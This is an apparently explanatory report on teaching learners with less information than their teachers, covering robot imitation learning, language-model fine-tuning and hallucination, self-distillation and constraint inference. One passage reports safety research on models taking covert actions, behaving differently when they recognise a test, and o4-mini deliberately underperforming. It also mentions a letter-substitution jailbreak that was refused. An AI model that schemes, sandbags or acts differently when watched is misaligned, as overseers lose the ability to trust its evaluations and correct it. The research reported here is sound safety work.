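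Further gains in the same study came from improving the student's navigation rather than the teacher. The student had received its route one target point at a time, and it sometimes steered toward that point through obstacles. Changing how the network processed the point raised the two scores to 40.70 and 87.26, and adding the previous and following points raised them to 42.13 and 89.29. With more data, more sensors and a larger image network, the final student reached 62 and 95.2. It still drove poorly in unfamiliar places. In a town missing from its training data, it scored 4.04 on a version of the driving score adjusted for distance, compared with 58.50 for PDM-Lite.

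### Actions the teacher has no reason to show

The driving teacher and its student need the same kinds of action, since both steer, accelerate and brake. In other tasks the student also has to look around for information the teacher already has, so the teacher never demonstrates looking around.

To isolate the problem, Mammadov and colleagues built TunnelVision, an eight-by-eight grid that an agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Obstacles block random cells, and hitting one ends the attempt. At each step the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or turn to face another way. The teacher observes every neighbouring cell, while the student observes only the three in front of it.

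Turning wastes a step for the teacher, which already observes the cells beside it and can move sideways without risk. A student that copies these movements walks sideways into cells it has not checked. The shortest route takes ten moves, so if each carried a 20% risk of collision, the student would reach the goal 11% of the time. In the experiment, the teacher always reached the goal, and the student did so in 12% of attempts.

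DAgger raised the figure only to 15%. It had worked on problems like the icy road because the car got the evidence it needed, wheel slips, just by driving. In TunnelVision, the evidence appears only after the student turns. The teacher's label is always the best move for an agent that can already see all the obstacles, and that move is never to turn and look.

Weihs and colleagues give a simpler example. A goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the student starts in the middle. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead. The teacher walks straight to the goal in 10 steps. A sensible student would walk towards one end until it could see it, and turn back if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A student that clones the teacher steps left or right at random until an end comes into view, because the teacher went left half the time and right half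 the time. That takes 81 steps on average, and reaching the goal takes another 10.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and student could see. The student did nearly as well as possible when both could see equally far, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. Restricting the teacher to the student's sensors would remove this mismatch, but a teacher that has to learn from camera images is as hard to train as a student learning by trial and error, which is the difficulty the two-stage recipe was meant to avoid.

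### Letting the student depart from the teacher

One alternative is to leave the teacher alone and let the student learn from rewards wherever copying fails. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, decides this separately for each situation. It adds a second output to the student's network and trains that output purely by imitation. If this output can reproduce the teacher's action, the student evidently has the necessary information. The training loss is

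*w* × (imitation loss) + (1 − *w*) × (reward-based loss), with *w* = exp(−α*d*),

where *d* is the divergence between the teacher and the purely imitating output, and α is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. In the earlier left-or-right example, *d* is ln 2. With α = 5, the imitation loss then gets a weight of about 3%, and the student learns almost entirely from rewards.

In the game with the doors, ADVISOR learned the combination and earned a reward of 1, while pure imitation earned −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning earned 0. In realistic simulated homes, where the student had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the student had to find a particular kind of object, reinforcement learning alone succeeded slightly more often than ADVISOR, 31.6% to 29.9%.

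COSIL, from Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, instead builds the teacher's advice into the student's reward:

*r*(*s*_t, *a*_t) − α*D*(π_T(*s*_t), π_S(*h*_t)).

The penalty *D* grows as the student's behaviour departs from the teacher's, and *h*_t is the student's history. In one task, a car has to reach a green flag that may be to its left or its right. The teacher knows which side and drives straight there, but the student can find out only by first visiting a blue flag. This detour may reduce the student's agreement with the teacher at first, but afterwards the student can do exactly what the teacher would, so both its reward and its agreement improve. In another task, two blocks look identical but one is fixed to the table, and the student has to test them to find the one it can lift. COSIL equalled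 or beat the rival methods on six such tasks, and the block-lifting policy also worked on a physical robot.

Both methods need a reward function and many trials in which the student acts from its own sensors, so they bring back much of the work that the two-stage recipe was meant to avoid. Some trials end in accidents, which limits the methods to simulators and harmless tasks. ADVISOR also has to train the extra output before its weights are meaningful. COSIL adjusts α automatically, but only to meet a target for how far the student may depart from the teacher on average, and finding a good target required a search for each task.

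Privileged information can also be used to judge the student's actions instead of demonstrating better ones. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) estimates the advantage of each action as

*Q*(*s*, *z*, *a*) − *V*(*s*, *z*),

where *s* is the full state and *z* summarises what the student has observed so far. *Q* is the expected total reward after action *a*, and *V* the expected total before the choice. The student's policy uses only *z*, but during training it puts more weight on actions with a high advantage. Looking around can therefore earn credit if it leads to better results, even though no teacher ever did it.

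### Changing what the teacher learns

Other methods adapt the teacher to the student. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) introduces adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), which trains the teacher to maximise the reward that the student earns by imitating it, rather than the teacher's own reward. In the paper's tests, students of such a teacher did better than students of a fixed teacher and better than direct reinforcement learning. However, the teacher must be a network that can keep learning alongside the student, which rules out rule-based teachers such as PDM-Lite.

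Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, penalise the teacher whenever the student cannot match it. Their method, often called SITT, trains the two together, and the teacher maximises

E[*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ KL(π_T ‖ π_S)],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Rendering the student's camera images at every step would be slow, so a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's observations. In one test, a path led through a maze of lava, and the student could not tell path from lava. A teacher trained alone took the path. With the penalty, it went round the maze, and the student followed safely. The teacher thus learned a precaution that it did not need for itself.

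The penalty can also lead the teacher to act in ways that help the student see. In one simulated task, a drone had to avoid pillars that the student could see only through a forward-facing camera. The SITT teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. Its student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 5% for a clone of an ordinary teacher and 8% with DAgger. Much of this gain came from a final layer that teacher and student share, since a version with that layer but without the penalty reached 38%. The penalty mattered more when a robot arm had to open a drawer. The teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the view of the handle, and the student's success rate rose from 61% without the penalty to 88% with it.

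RAIL, short for representation-aligned imitation learning, leaves the reward unchanged and restricts what the teacher's policy can use. It relies on two encoders, networks that convert an observation into a list of numbers. One encodes the teacher's observations and the other the student's. The encoders train on pairs of observations from the same moment, so that the two lists in a pair match each other and differ from those of other moments. With *x*_i for the teacher's list and *y*_i for the student's, the main part of the loss is

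−log [exp(*x*_i · *y*_i / τ) / Σ exp(*x*_i · *y*_j / τ)],

averaged over the pairs and combined with the same expression with the roles reversed. The product *x* · *y* measures similarity, the sum runs over all the student's lists in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss favours the closest match. An obstacle that only the teacher observes doesn't help to pick out the matching list, so the encoder has no reason to record it.

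The teacher's policy then trains by reinforcement learning on the encoded observations. These updates must not change the encoders, because the teacher could get more reward if its encoder let private information back in. When Mammadov and colleagues let the updates change the encoders in TunnelVision, the teacher still succeeded 99% of the time, but the student succeeded only 18% of the time. Two other terms in the loss keep paired lists nearly identical and limit how much encoder changes disturb the policy. Training alternates between the encoders and the policy, and the finished student runs the teacher's policy with the student's own encoder.

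In TunnelVision, filtering the teacher's inputs removes its side view. Moving sideways now leads to collisions, so the teacher learns to turn and look first. Obstacles it can't see still end its attempts, so it has a reason to be careful about what it can't observe. Filtering a rule-based teacher's inputs doesn't have this effect, because that teacher doesn't learn from its collisions.

Mammadov and colleagues also compared the methods on three other tasks. In Corners, the teacher has the target's location, which is one of four corners, while the student has to search for it. In CollectHealth, the teacher has the positions of five boxes in a room, and the student has a camera. In QuarterCheetah, the task is to control a running robot, and the student gets only the right half of the picture. The table gives each student's success rate, or its total reward for QuarterCheetah.

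| Method | TunnelVision | Corners | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 24% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 15% | 38% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 0% | 28% | 8% | −308 |
| SITT | 74% | 37% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

When the students received the missing information, cloning, DAgger, COSIL and SITT all matched or came close to their teachers. This supports the explanation that the mismatch in observations caused the failures. In Corners, a small network trained to predict the target from the RAIL teacher's encoded observations was right 25.4% of the time, about chance level for four corners, but it predicted the agent's own position perfectly.

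The comparison probably underrates COSIL, because it used the same limit in every task on how far the learner could depart from the teacher. SITT did poorly partly because the penalty weakened its teachers, lowering the running teacher's reward from 2,187 to 963. Reinforcement learning without a teacher solved both grid tasks completely, so RAIL outperformed it only on the tasks with images. RAIL also needs paired observations of the same moments, which a simulator can easily supply but separate recordings may not. It has no formal guarantee that all private information is removed.

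### Planners that know less

Giving a teacher less information will often make it perform worse, but may make its student perform better. Meher, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Racing the Clock*, using simulated homes where a robot had to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as it could within a fixed number of steps. The student was a vision-language model that received only video, the instruction and a countdown.

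They compared three planners as teachers. The object-level planner had the location of every target, so it only had to work out the best route between them. The room-level planner had information about the rooms it had entered, the objects it had seen and what was visible through doorways. It used records of other buildings to estimate what unexplored rooms might contain. The third, a frontier planner, simply headed for unexplored space. The table shows the average share of targets found.

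| Planner | Planner, 400 steps | Its student, 400 steps | Planner, 2,000 steps | Its student, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level | 99.8% | 45.0% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Room-level | 91.6% | 58.0% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| Frontier | 52.1% | 44.5% | 93.8% | 68.5% |

With 150 steps, the object-level planner found twice as many targets as the room-level planner (91.3% against 45.7%), but its student found fewer than the room-level planner's student (28.3% against 31.6%). The students' margins of error are about 7 percentage points either way, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the room-level planner's student was ahead at all four step limits tested, and it stayed ahead when the researchers removed the countdown from both students' training data.

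Averaging explains why a planner that knows every location might be a worse teacher. From the same doorway, the object-level planner turns left in one home and right in another, depending on chairs the student can't see. The room-level planner's choices depend on facts the student could observe or learn from experience, such as that dining rooms usually contain chairs. Meher and colleagues suggest giving a teacher this kind of information but withholding anything the student can discover only by acting.

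The two planners also divided up the task differently, one into objects and the other into rooms, so the experiment does not establish that the withheld information caused the difference. Meher and colleagues propose two more planners to separate these effects, one that plans by room but knows what every room contains, and one that plans by object but knows only the objects it has already seen. Better teaching would not close the whole gap in any case. With 800 steps or more, over 90% of the best student's forward moves covered ground it had already visited, which suggests it also needed a better memory of where it had been.

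## Language models taught by better-informed teachers

Language models can also learn from teachers that have more information than they do. A model writes using the text in its context and the facts stored in its parameters during earlier training. Whoever produced its training examples may also have had a reference book, a page of safety rules or the answer to the problem. Researchers themselves draw the comparison with robots when a model learns from a copy of itself that has read the answer. When the extra information is facts or rules, the comparison with extra sensors is this report's interpretation.

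### Facts the model cannot recall

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning from written answers. For example, a person asked where a little-known novelist was born might look it up and write "Lyon". That person follows a sound rule, answering when they know and saying so when they don't, but the training example contains only the question and the answer.

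Suppose the writers can answer 95% of the questions and admit ignorance on the rest, while the model can recall the answers to 60%, and the two are unrelated. Then

P(confident answer | model cannot recall) = 0.95,

the same as for the questions it can recall. A model that copies this pattern will answer confidently 95% of the time when it has nothing to go on. The action transfers, but the reason for it, that the writer had checked, does not. The safety margin here is the readiness to say "I don't know", and it follows the gaps in the writers' knowledge instead of the gaps in the model's.

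A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned these facts slowly, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given in unfamiliar training examples. So relabelling those examples "I don't know" can teach a model to give that answer to unfamiliar questions, because the labels then depend on what the model can recall.

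Copying confident answers is only part of the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, recreated the experiment on new facts. They asked a model each question many times to separate facts it always got right from facts it never got right. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had always got right. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these test facts reached 93%, then fell to 78% as it memorised the new facts. After training on familiar facts alone, its accuracy was 96%.

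To find the cause, Kaplan's team taught the model invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million realistic names lowered accuracy on previously known facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. Both kinds were equally new to the model, so they should have done equal harm if it were merely learning to answer regardless of what it knows. Instead, new facts apparently interfere with similar old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

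Kaplan and colleagues counted only mistakes on questions that the model used to answer correctly. This measures forgetting rather than bluffing on questions the model could never answer, so their result does not rule out imitation as a cause of bluffing. They reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 by penalising departures from an earlier snapshot of the model, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This remedy preserves earlier knowledge without teaching the model to recognise questions it can't answer.

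### Rules that disappear from the prompt

A student can make up for missing rules more easily than for missing facts. In context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes, the teacher is a model with instructions in its context, and the student learns to respond the same way without them. The training loss is

KL(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*)),

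where *C* is the instructions, *X* the text that follows, *p*₀ the original model and *p*_θ the student. The motive was practical, since a long prompt takes up context space and computing time. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, showed that a student can also absorb the working for eight-digit addition, and that developers can overwrite old instructions with new ones. A newer version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), trains on responses that the student itself writes without the instructions.

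The instructions can be the same in every example, whereas a siren sounds only on some trips. When they are the same, the student doesn't have to average over different instructions and can in principle match the teacher exactly. This is harder for unfamiliar requests, because the examples show only how the teacher followed the instructions in particular cases.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to transfer the reason together with the action. Earlier methods used safety rules only to produce training labels, so the model had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's method has four steps:

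1. Train a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer, to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the rules that bear on each request into the model's context, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to them and then an answer. Filter out poor examples and delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model on what remains. The chains of thought still discuss the rules, so the model learns both their content and how to apply them.
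4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

OpenAI reported that its model o1, trained this way, was better at avoiding harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user used a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, reasoned about the policy and refused. OpenAI also reported that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations, but its announcement included no figures for this.

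Other tests on unfamiliar requests gave mixed results. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training models to reason from guidelines protected them better against new kinds of attack than training them only to refuse. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that students often kept unsafe behaviour from before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six students on reasoning from seven teachers. The requests came from the 41,000 that *STAR-1* (2025) had paired with safety policies. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to these training requests, but their students were not reliably safer on three sets of harmful prompts absent from the training data.

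The students had learned to reason about safety, but the same prompt could produce a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. Even when a student gave a harmful answer, it tended to reason first, and in a significant share of these cases, more than half of eight attempts at the same prompt were safe. The unsafe answers resembled the student's original model more closely than the safe ones did, in word probabilities and in internal activity. When Pathmanathan and Huang selected the attempt whose internal activity differed most from the original model's, the success rate of attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average, but scores on two general tests also fell, by 8% and 11%.

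OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, applied deliberative alignment to covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, teaching o3 to reason about rules against such behaviour reduced the rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, which itself made covert actions less frequent, according to the news site The Decoder.

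The action had clearly changed, but the score could not establish whether the model was following the rules or responding to the test. For this reason, Apollo Research argues that researchers need to find out why behaviour changed, not only whether it did. In a comment on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, one of the researchers described the effect of further training to improve the capabilities of a smaller model, o4-mini. In one test, the model had never deliberately underperformed after the safety training, but after the further training it did so in 14 of 600 samples, and its reasoning cited the rules in none of the 14. The team left this finding out of the paper because they had not validated it rigorously enough.

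### A copy that has read the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced for reasoning problems, teacher and student are copies of the same model. Only the teacher's context includes the worked solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set out the steps. The student writes an attempt from the problem alone. At each position, the teacher reads the attempt so far and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, but writes nothing itself. Training then reduces the average over all positions *n* of

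KL(*p*_T(· | *x*, *y**, *y*_<n) ‖ *p*_S(· | *x*, *y*_<n)),

where *x* is the problem, *y** the solution and *y*_<n the student's text before position *n*. As in DAgger, the feedback concerns situations that the student itself produced. It covers every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single mark for the finished answer, and it needs no larger model.

Robert and Qader connect this method to the imitation gap and to camera-based driving students trained by better-informed teachers. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same averaging rule for text, with the average taken over the solutions that are possible given what the student has read. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) measures the unavoidable remainder as mutual information, which is how much knowing the solution helps predict the teacher's next token.

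Even a teacher that performs a task perfectly can teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to write a string of *T* binary digits that are all the same. The student picks each digit by a coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−*T*), or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher has read the student's whole attempt and recommends its last digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself, it would always succeed. But the last digit is unrelated to those before it, so at each position the teacher recommends 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student already does this, so training changes nothing.

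Unlike a learner that cannot hear a siren, a student that lacks a mathematical solution can often work it out from the problem. But this takes false starts and checks, which the teacher does not need because it already has the solution. The closest parallel, again an interpretation, is the TunnelVision grid, where the teacher never needed to turn and look.

### Fewer doubts and fewer checks

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how a model's writing changes when its context contains a solution. They counted how often ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 hard problems.

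| | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 98% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,054 | 1,873 |
| Doubt words per answer | 182.5 | 8.8 |
| Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | 14.0 | 4.7 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, either all written with access to the solution or all written without it. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its score was 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, but 20.2% after training on answers written with it. The two sets of answers differed greatly in length, so this comparison alone does not prove that the missing doubt caused the lower score. In a separate test, Kim, Luo and colleagues penalised the doubt words during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no better-informed teacher. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though less than under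 self-distillation.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four did worse on AIME 2024. The strongest fell from 50% to 30%, and another fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, though the test has only 30 questions, so the second drop is a difference of four questions. The reasoning models among the four also corrected their own mistakes less often.

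Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that write long chains of thought. All five scored lower after self-distillation, by up to 17% of their original score. To separate the effect of the solution from the effect of distillation, the researchers trained the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in several ways.

| Teacher | Student's average score on three competitions |
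|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger model, given only the problem | 39.2% |
| Larger model, also given the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, given the solution | 30.8% |

The same larger model improved the student when teaching with less information but harmed it when teaching with more. The student wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the uninformed larger model, and 2.54 times after learning from the informed one. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Across the five self-distilled models, words associated with checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and words for backtracking and hedging also became slightly less frequent.

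These students did as well as before or better when they had to answer briefly, but did worse when they could think at length. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the loss of doubt caused the lower scores. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

Students can even copy references to information they don't have. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found that a model allowed eight tries solved 76.4% of a set of problems unaided and 95.9% with the solutions in its context. The student it then taught fell from 66% to 56% on a different competition. Some of the student's answers mentioned "the given solution", although it had received none. The teacher's action, in the form of its confident wording, transferred without the solution that justified the confidence. The thinking models also lost part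 of the margin because they checked their work less.

### When the extra information helps

Whether self-distillation helps or harms a student can depend heavily on how the student writes during training. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) paired a teacher in thinking mode with a student that answered directly, then tested the student in thinking mode. The student improved by 1.8 percentage points when the teacher had no solution, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 when it had a polished solution, so much of the gain came from distillation itself. When the student instead wrote long chains of thought during training on the same problems and solutions, the gains became losses.

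The teacher made doubt words less probable in both set-ups, so this effect alone cannot explain why training helped in one and harmed in the other. Zhang, Chow and colleagues also tried removing the training penalty wherever the student had used a doubt word, but this hardly changed how often the student used such words and did not improve its accuracy. They tried this only with direct answers, where students were improving anyway, so the result does not settle what happened to the models that Kaur's team trained on long chains of thought.

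The effect of self-distillation also depends on how varied the problems are. Kim, Luo and colleagues report that it shortened the answers and raised the scores on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. A model trained on up to 128 mathematics problems also learned those problems quickly, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones, and the decline was largest with the smallest training set. Doubt gives the model a chance to notice a mistake on a new kind of problem, but may be wasted effort on a familiar one.

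Du and colleagues therefore match what the teacher sees to the student's progress. They break each solution into steps and show the teacher only the steps the student has reached and the next ones within reach. They also give less weight to feedback that is extremely surprising given the student's own predictions, because such feedback often depends on the hidden solution. With eight tries per problem, students taught this way solved 72.5% of problems across four competitions, 6.7 percentage points more than with standard self-distillation. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra information on tasks for AI agents. How much the information helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the student would learn. It was more useful to check whether the teacher's disagreement with the student was concentrated on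 the steps where the student had gone wrong.

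## What inferred constraints and rewards lose when features are missing

A learner that copies a detour or a confident answer learns the action but not the reason for it. Inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference try to infer the reason, which should transfer better to new surroundings. For example, a robot that has inferred why people walk around one patch of floor can avoid similar patches elsewhere.

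The robot has to express the reason people avoided the patch in terms of its own features, the quantities it can compute from its observations, such as position, brightness or speed. If it has no feature for that reason, it may attribute the avoidance to another feature that happened to be there too, or find no reason at all.

### Forbidding what nobody did

An influential method, from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares what people did with what they would probably have done in the absence of any prohibition. A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, R(ξ) is its total reward, and the demonstrator chooses it with probability

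P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β describes how reliably the demonstrator picks high-reward trajectories. When β is zero, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing a trajectory with the highest reward approaches 1.

A constraint C rules out some trajectories, so the sum shrinks from Z to Z(C), and every trajectory that remains becomes more probable. For *N* independent demonstrations that all respect C, the likelihood of the demonstrations rises by a factor of

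(Z / Z(C))^*N* = 1 / (1 − *p*_C)^*N*,

where *p*_C is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would have violated C. If even one demonstration violates C, the likelihood is zero. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained person would most probably have broken, among those that nobody broke.

By the same reasoning, an action's absence means little if nobody had a reason to take it. In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The algorithm missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any demonstrators would have made that move anyway.

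To avoid forbidding everything that wasn't demonstrated, the algorithm adds one prohibition at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and stops when the next one would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. When the threshold for adding prohibitions was very low and there were fewer than ten demonstrations, a large share of the prohibitions it added were false.

Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm received only positions on a grid of one-foot squares, yet it correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, though it also wrongly marked three other squares. It needed no obstacle feature because the obstacle did not move, so position alone could identify it.

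### Wet floor that the robot cannot see

A hazard that moves is harder to infer. For example, a hospital porter might carry supplies between two wards by any of four equally good routes, avoiding wet floor. A delivery robot that learns from the porter's trips can detect its own position and the brightness of the floor, but not water.

Let two of the routes stay wet throughout the demonstrations, and let these happen to be the two brightly lit ones. The porter uses only the dim routes. Without a constraint, each route has a probability of 1/4. The rule "avoid bright floor" leaves two routes and raises the probability of each to 1/2. After 20 demonstrations, the likelihood ratio in favour of this rule over no constraint is

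(1/2 ÷ 1/4)²⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

or about a million to one. Forbidding the two corridors by position would fit equally well, but the algorithm adds one prohibition at a time, and the rule about brightness covers both corridors at once. It therefore comes first.

The robot now stays out of the water, but only because it avoids bright floor. This is causal confusion again, in an inferred rule instead of a policy. If the leak moved to the two dim corridors, the robot would go through water on every trip, compared with half of its trips if it chose at random. Another 20 demonstrations under the original conditions would raise the ratio to about a trillion to one, but the rule would be no more correct. Even with a moisture sensor, the robot could not tell from these demonstrations whether to avoid wet floor or bright floor, because both rules exclude the same two routes and so have the same likelihood.

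Now suppose a single wet patch moves at random each day, blocking one of the four routes, and the porter takes one of the three dry ones. Over 20 days there is a 98.7% chance that all four routes appear in the recordings. Any rule that forbids one of them then contradicts a demonstration, so the robot infers no constraint. The recordings also look normal, because the porter uses each route about a quarter of the time, just as someone with no constraint would.

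A robot that also chooses its routes at random has a chance of

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

of hitting the wet patch at least once in ten runs. The porter never hit it.

The same 20 trips would have been strong evidence for the rule "avoid wet floor" if the robot had a feature recording which route was wet each day. The rule raises the probability of the porter's choice each day from 1/4 to 1/3, so the likelihood ratio in its favour over 20 trips is (4/3)²⁰, or about 315 to one.

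### How much of the reward is out of sight

The likelihood ratio doesn't reveal when a feature is missing, as the million-to-one support for a false rule shows. Someone who knows the true reward can directly measure the risk from missing features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, call this measure the teaching risk.

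Let φ(*s*) be the list of all features that matter in state *s*, and let the true reward be a weighted sum of them,

R(*s*) = **w** · φ(*s*),

with the weights scaled so that **w** has length 1. The learner receives only *A*φ(*s*), where the matrix *A* represents its view of the world. In the simplest case *A* just deletes some of the features. For each policy there is a list μ(π) of how much of each feature it is expected to accumulate, with later steps counting for less. The learner imitates the demonstrator by matching the totals it can observe, *A*μ(π).

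The teaching risk is

ρ = max **w** · *v*, over all *v* with *Av* = 0 and length at most 1.

Here *v* is a change in the feature totals that the learner cannot detect, and ρ is the most that such a change of length 1 can alter the reward. When some features are simply missing, ρ is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. It is 0 if the missing features do not affect the reward and 1 if every feature that affects the reward is missing.

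Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner matches the observable totals to within ε, its true reward differs from the demonstrator's by less than

ε/σ + ρ*d*.

The constant σ measures how strongly *A* registers the changes it does register, and *d* is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. More demonstrations and better training reduce ε but do not change the term ρ*d*.

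Their example is a row of five cells with rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent has to move one cell left or right at every step. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell, which has a reward of 0. All the weight therefore lies on the four features it lacks, and

ρ = √((1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1) / 2.5) = 1,

the highest possible value.

The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 a step before scaling. The learner sees the demonstrator pass through the middle cell at most once. Going left and alternating between the first two cells produces the same totals for the middle cell but earns −0.75 a step. The learner therefore cannot tell from its observations which policy is better.

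The learner also cannot explain the demonstrator's preferences. The demonstrator would return to the middle cell if it were desirable, and would not cross it after starting on the left if it were undesirable. More generally, Haug and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the best policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express with its own features, except a reward of zero everywhere. The same problem made the hypothetical doctors seem to choose badly a quarter of the time when the dataset omitted blood pressure.

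### Worse demonstrations or better features

In the five-cell world, giving the best demonstration is risky. The demonstrator could instead alternate between the middle cell and the cell to its right, which earns only 0.25 a step. The learner might still adopt the mirror image of this policy, but it would then lose 0.25 a step instead of 0.75. So a demonstrator who cannot change the learner's features can limit the damage by performing less well. The simulated teacher likewise performed less well when it went round the lava maze because its student could not tell path from lava.

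The weaker demonstration improves only the worst case. The rewards of each policy and its mirror image cancel out, so a learner equally likely to adopt either one earns zero reward on average, whichever demonstration it gets. The weaker demonstration therefore suits someone who cares more about avoiding a bad result than about getting a good one.

Alternatively, the demonstrator can supply a missing feature, which might mean installing a sensor on a machine or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. If the five-cell learner gains a sensor for the right-hand cell, the risk calculated from the remaining missing weights falls only modestly, to √(1.5/2.5), or 0.77. The sensor still solves the problem, because only the best policy visits the right-hand cell as often as the demonstrator does. The bound is pessimistic in general. In experiments on larger grids, Haug and colleagues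 found that learners often did well despite a fairly high risk, and that their results became less variable as the risk fell.

The paper proposes a simple procedure for choosing which features to supply. In each round, the demonstrator picks from a fixed list the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains again. The list must be limited, or the demonstrator could supply the true reward as a feature. In grids with a few valuable squares and a few dangerous ones, the procedure usually supplied the feature for one of those squares first. It did much better than supplying features at random. Another procedure, which simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature, did slightly better but took far longer and required knowledge of how the learner learns.

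The procedure requires a demonstrator who knows both the true weights and what the learner can observe. An engineer may know both for a simulated task. The porter probably doesn't know that the robot can't detect water, and may never have thought of dryness as a reason for choosing a route.

### The point of no return

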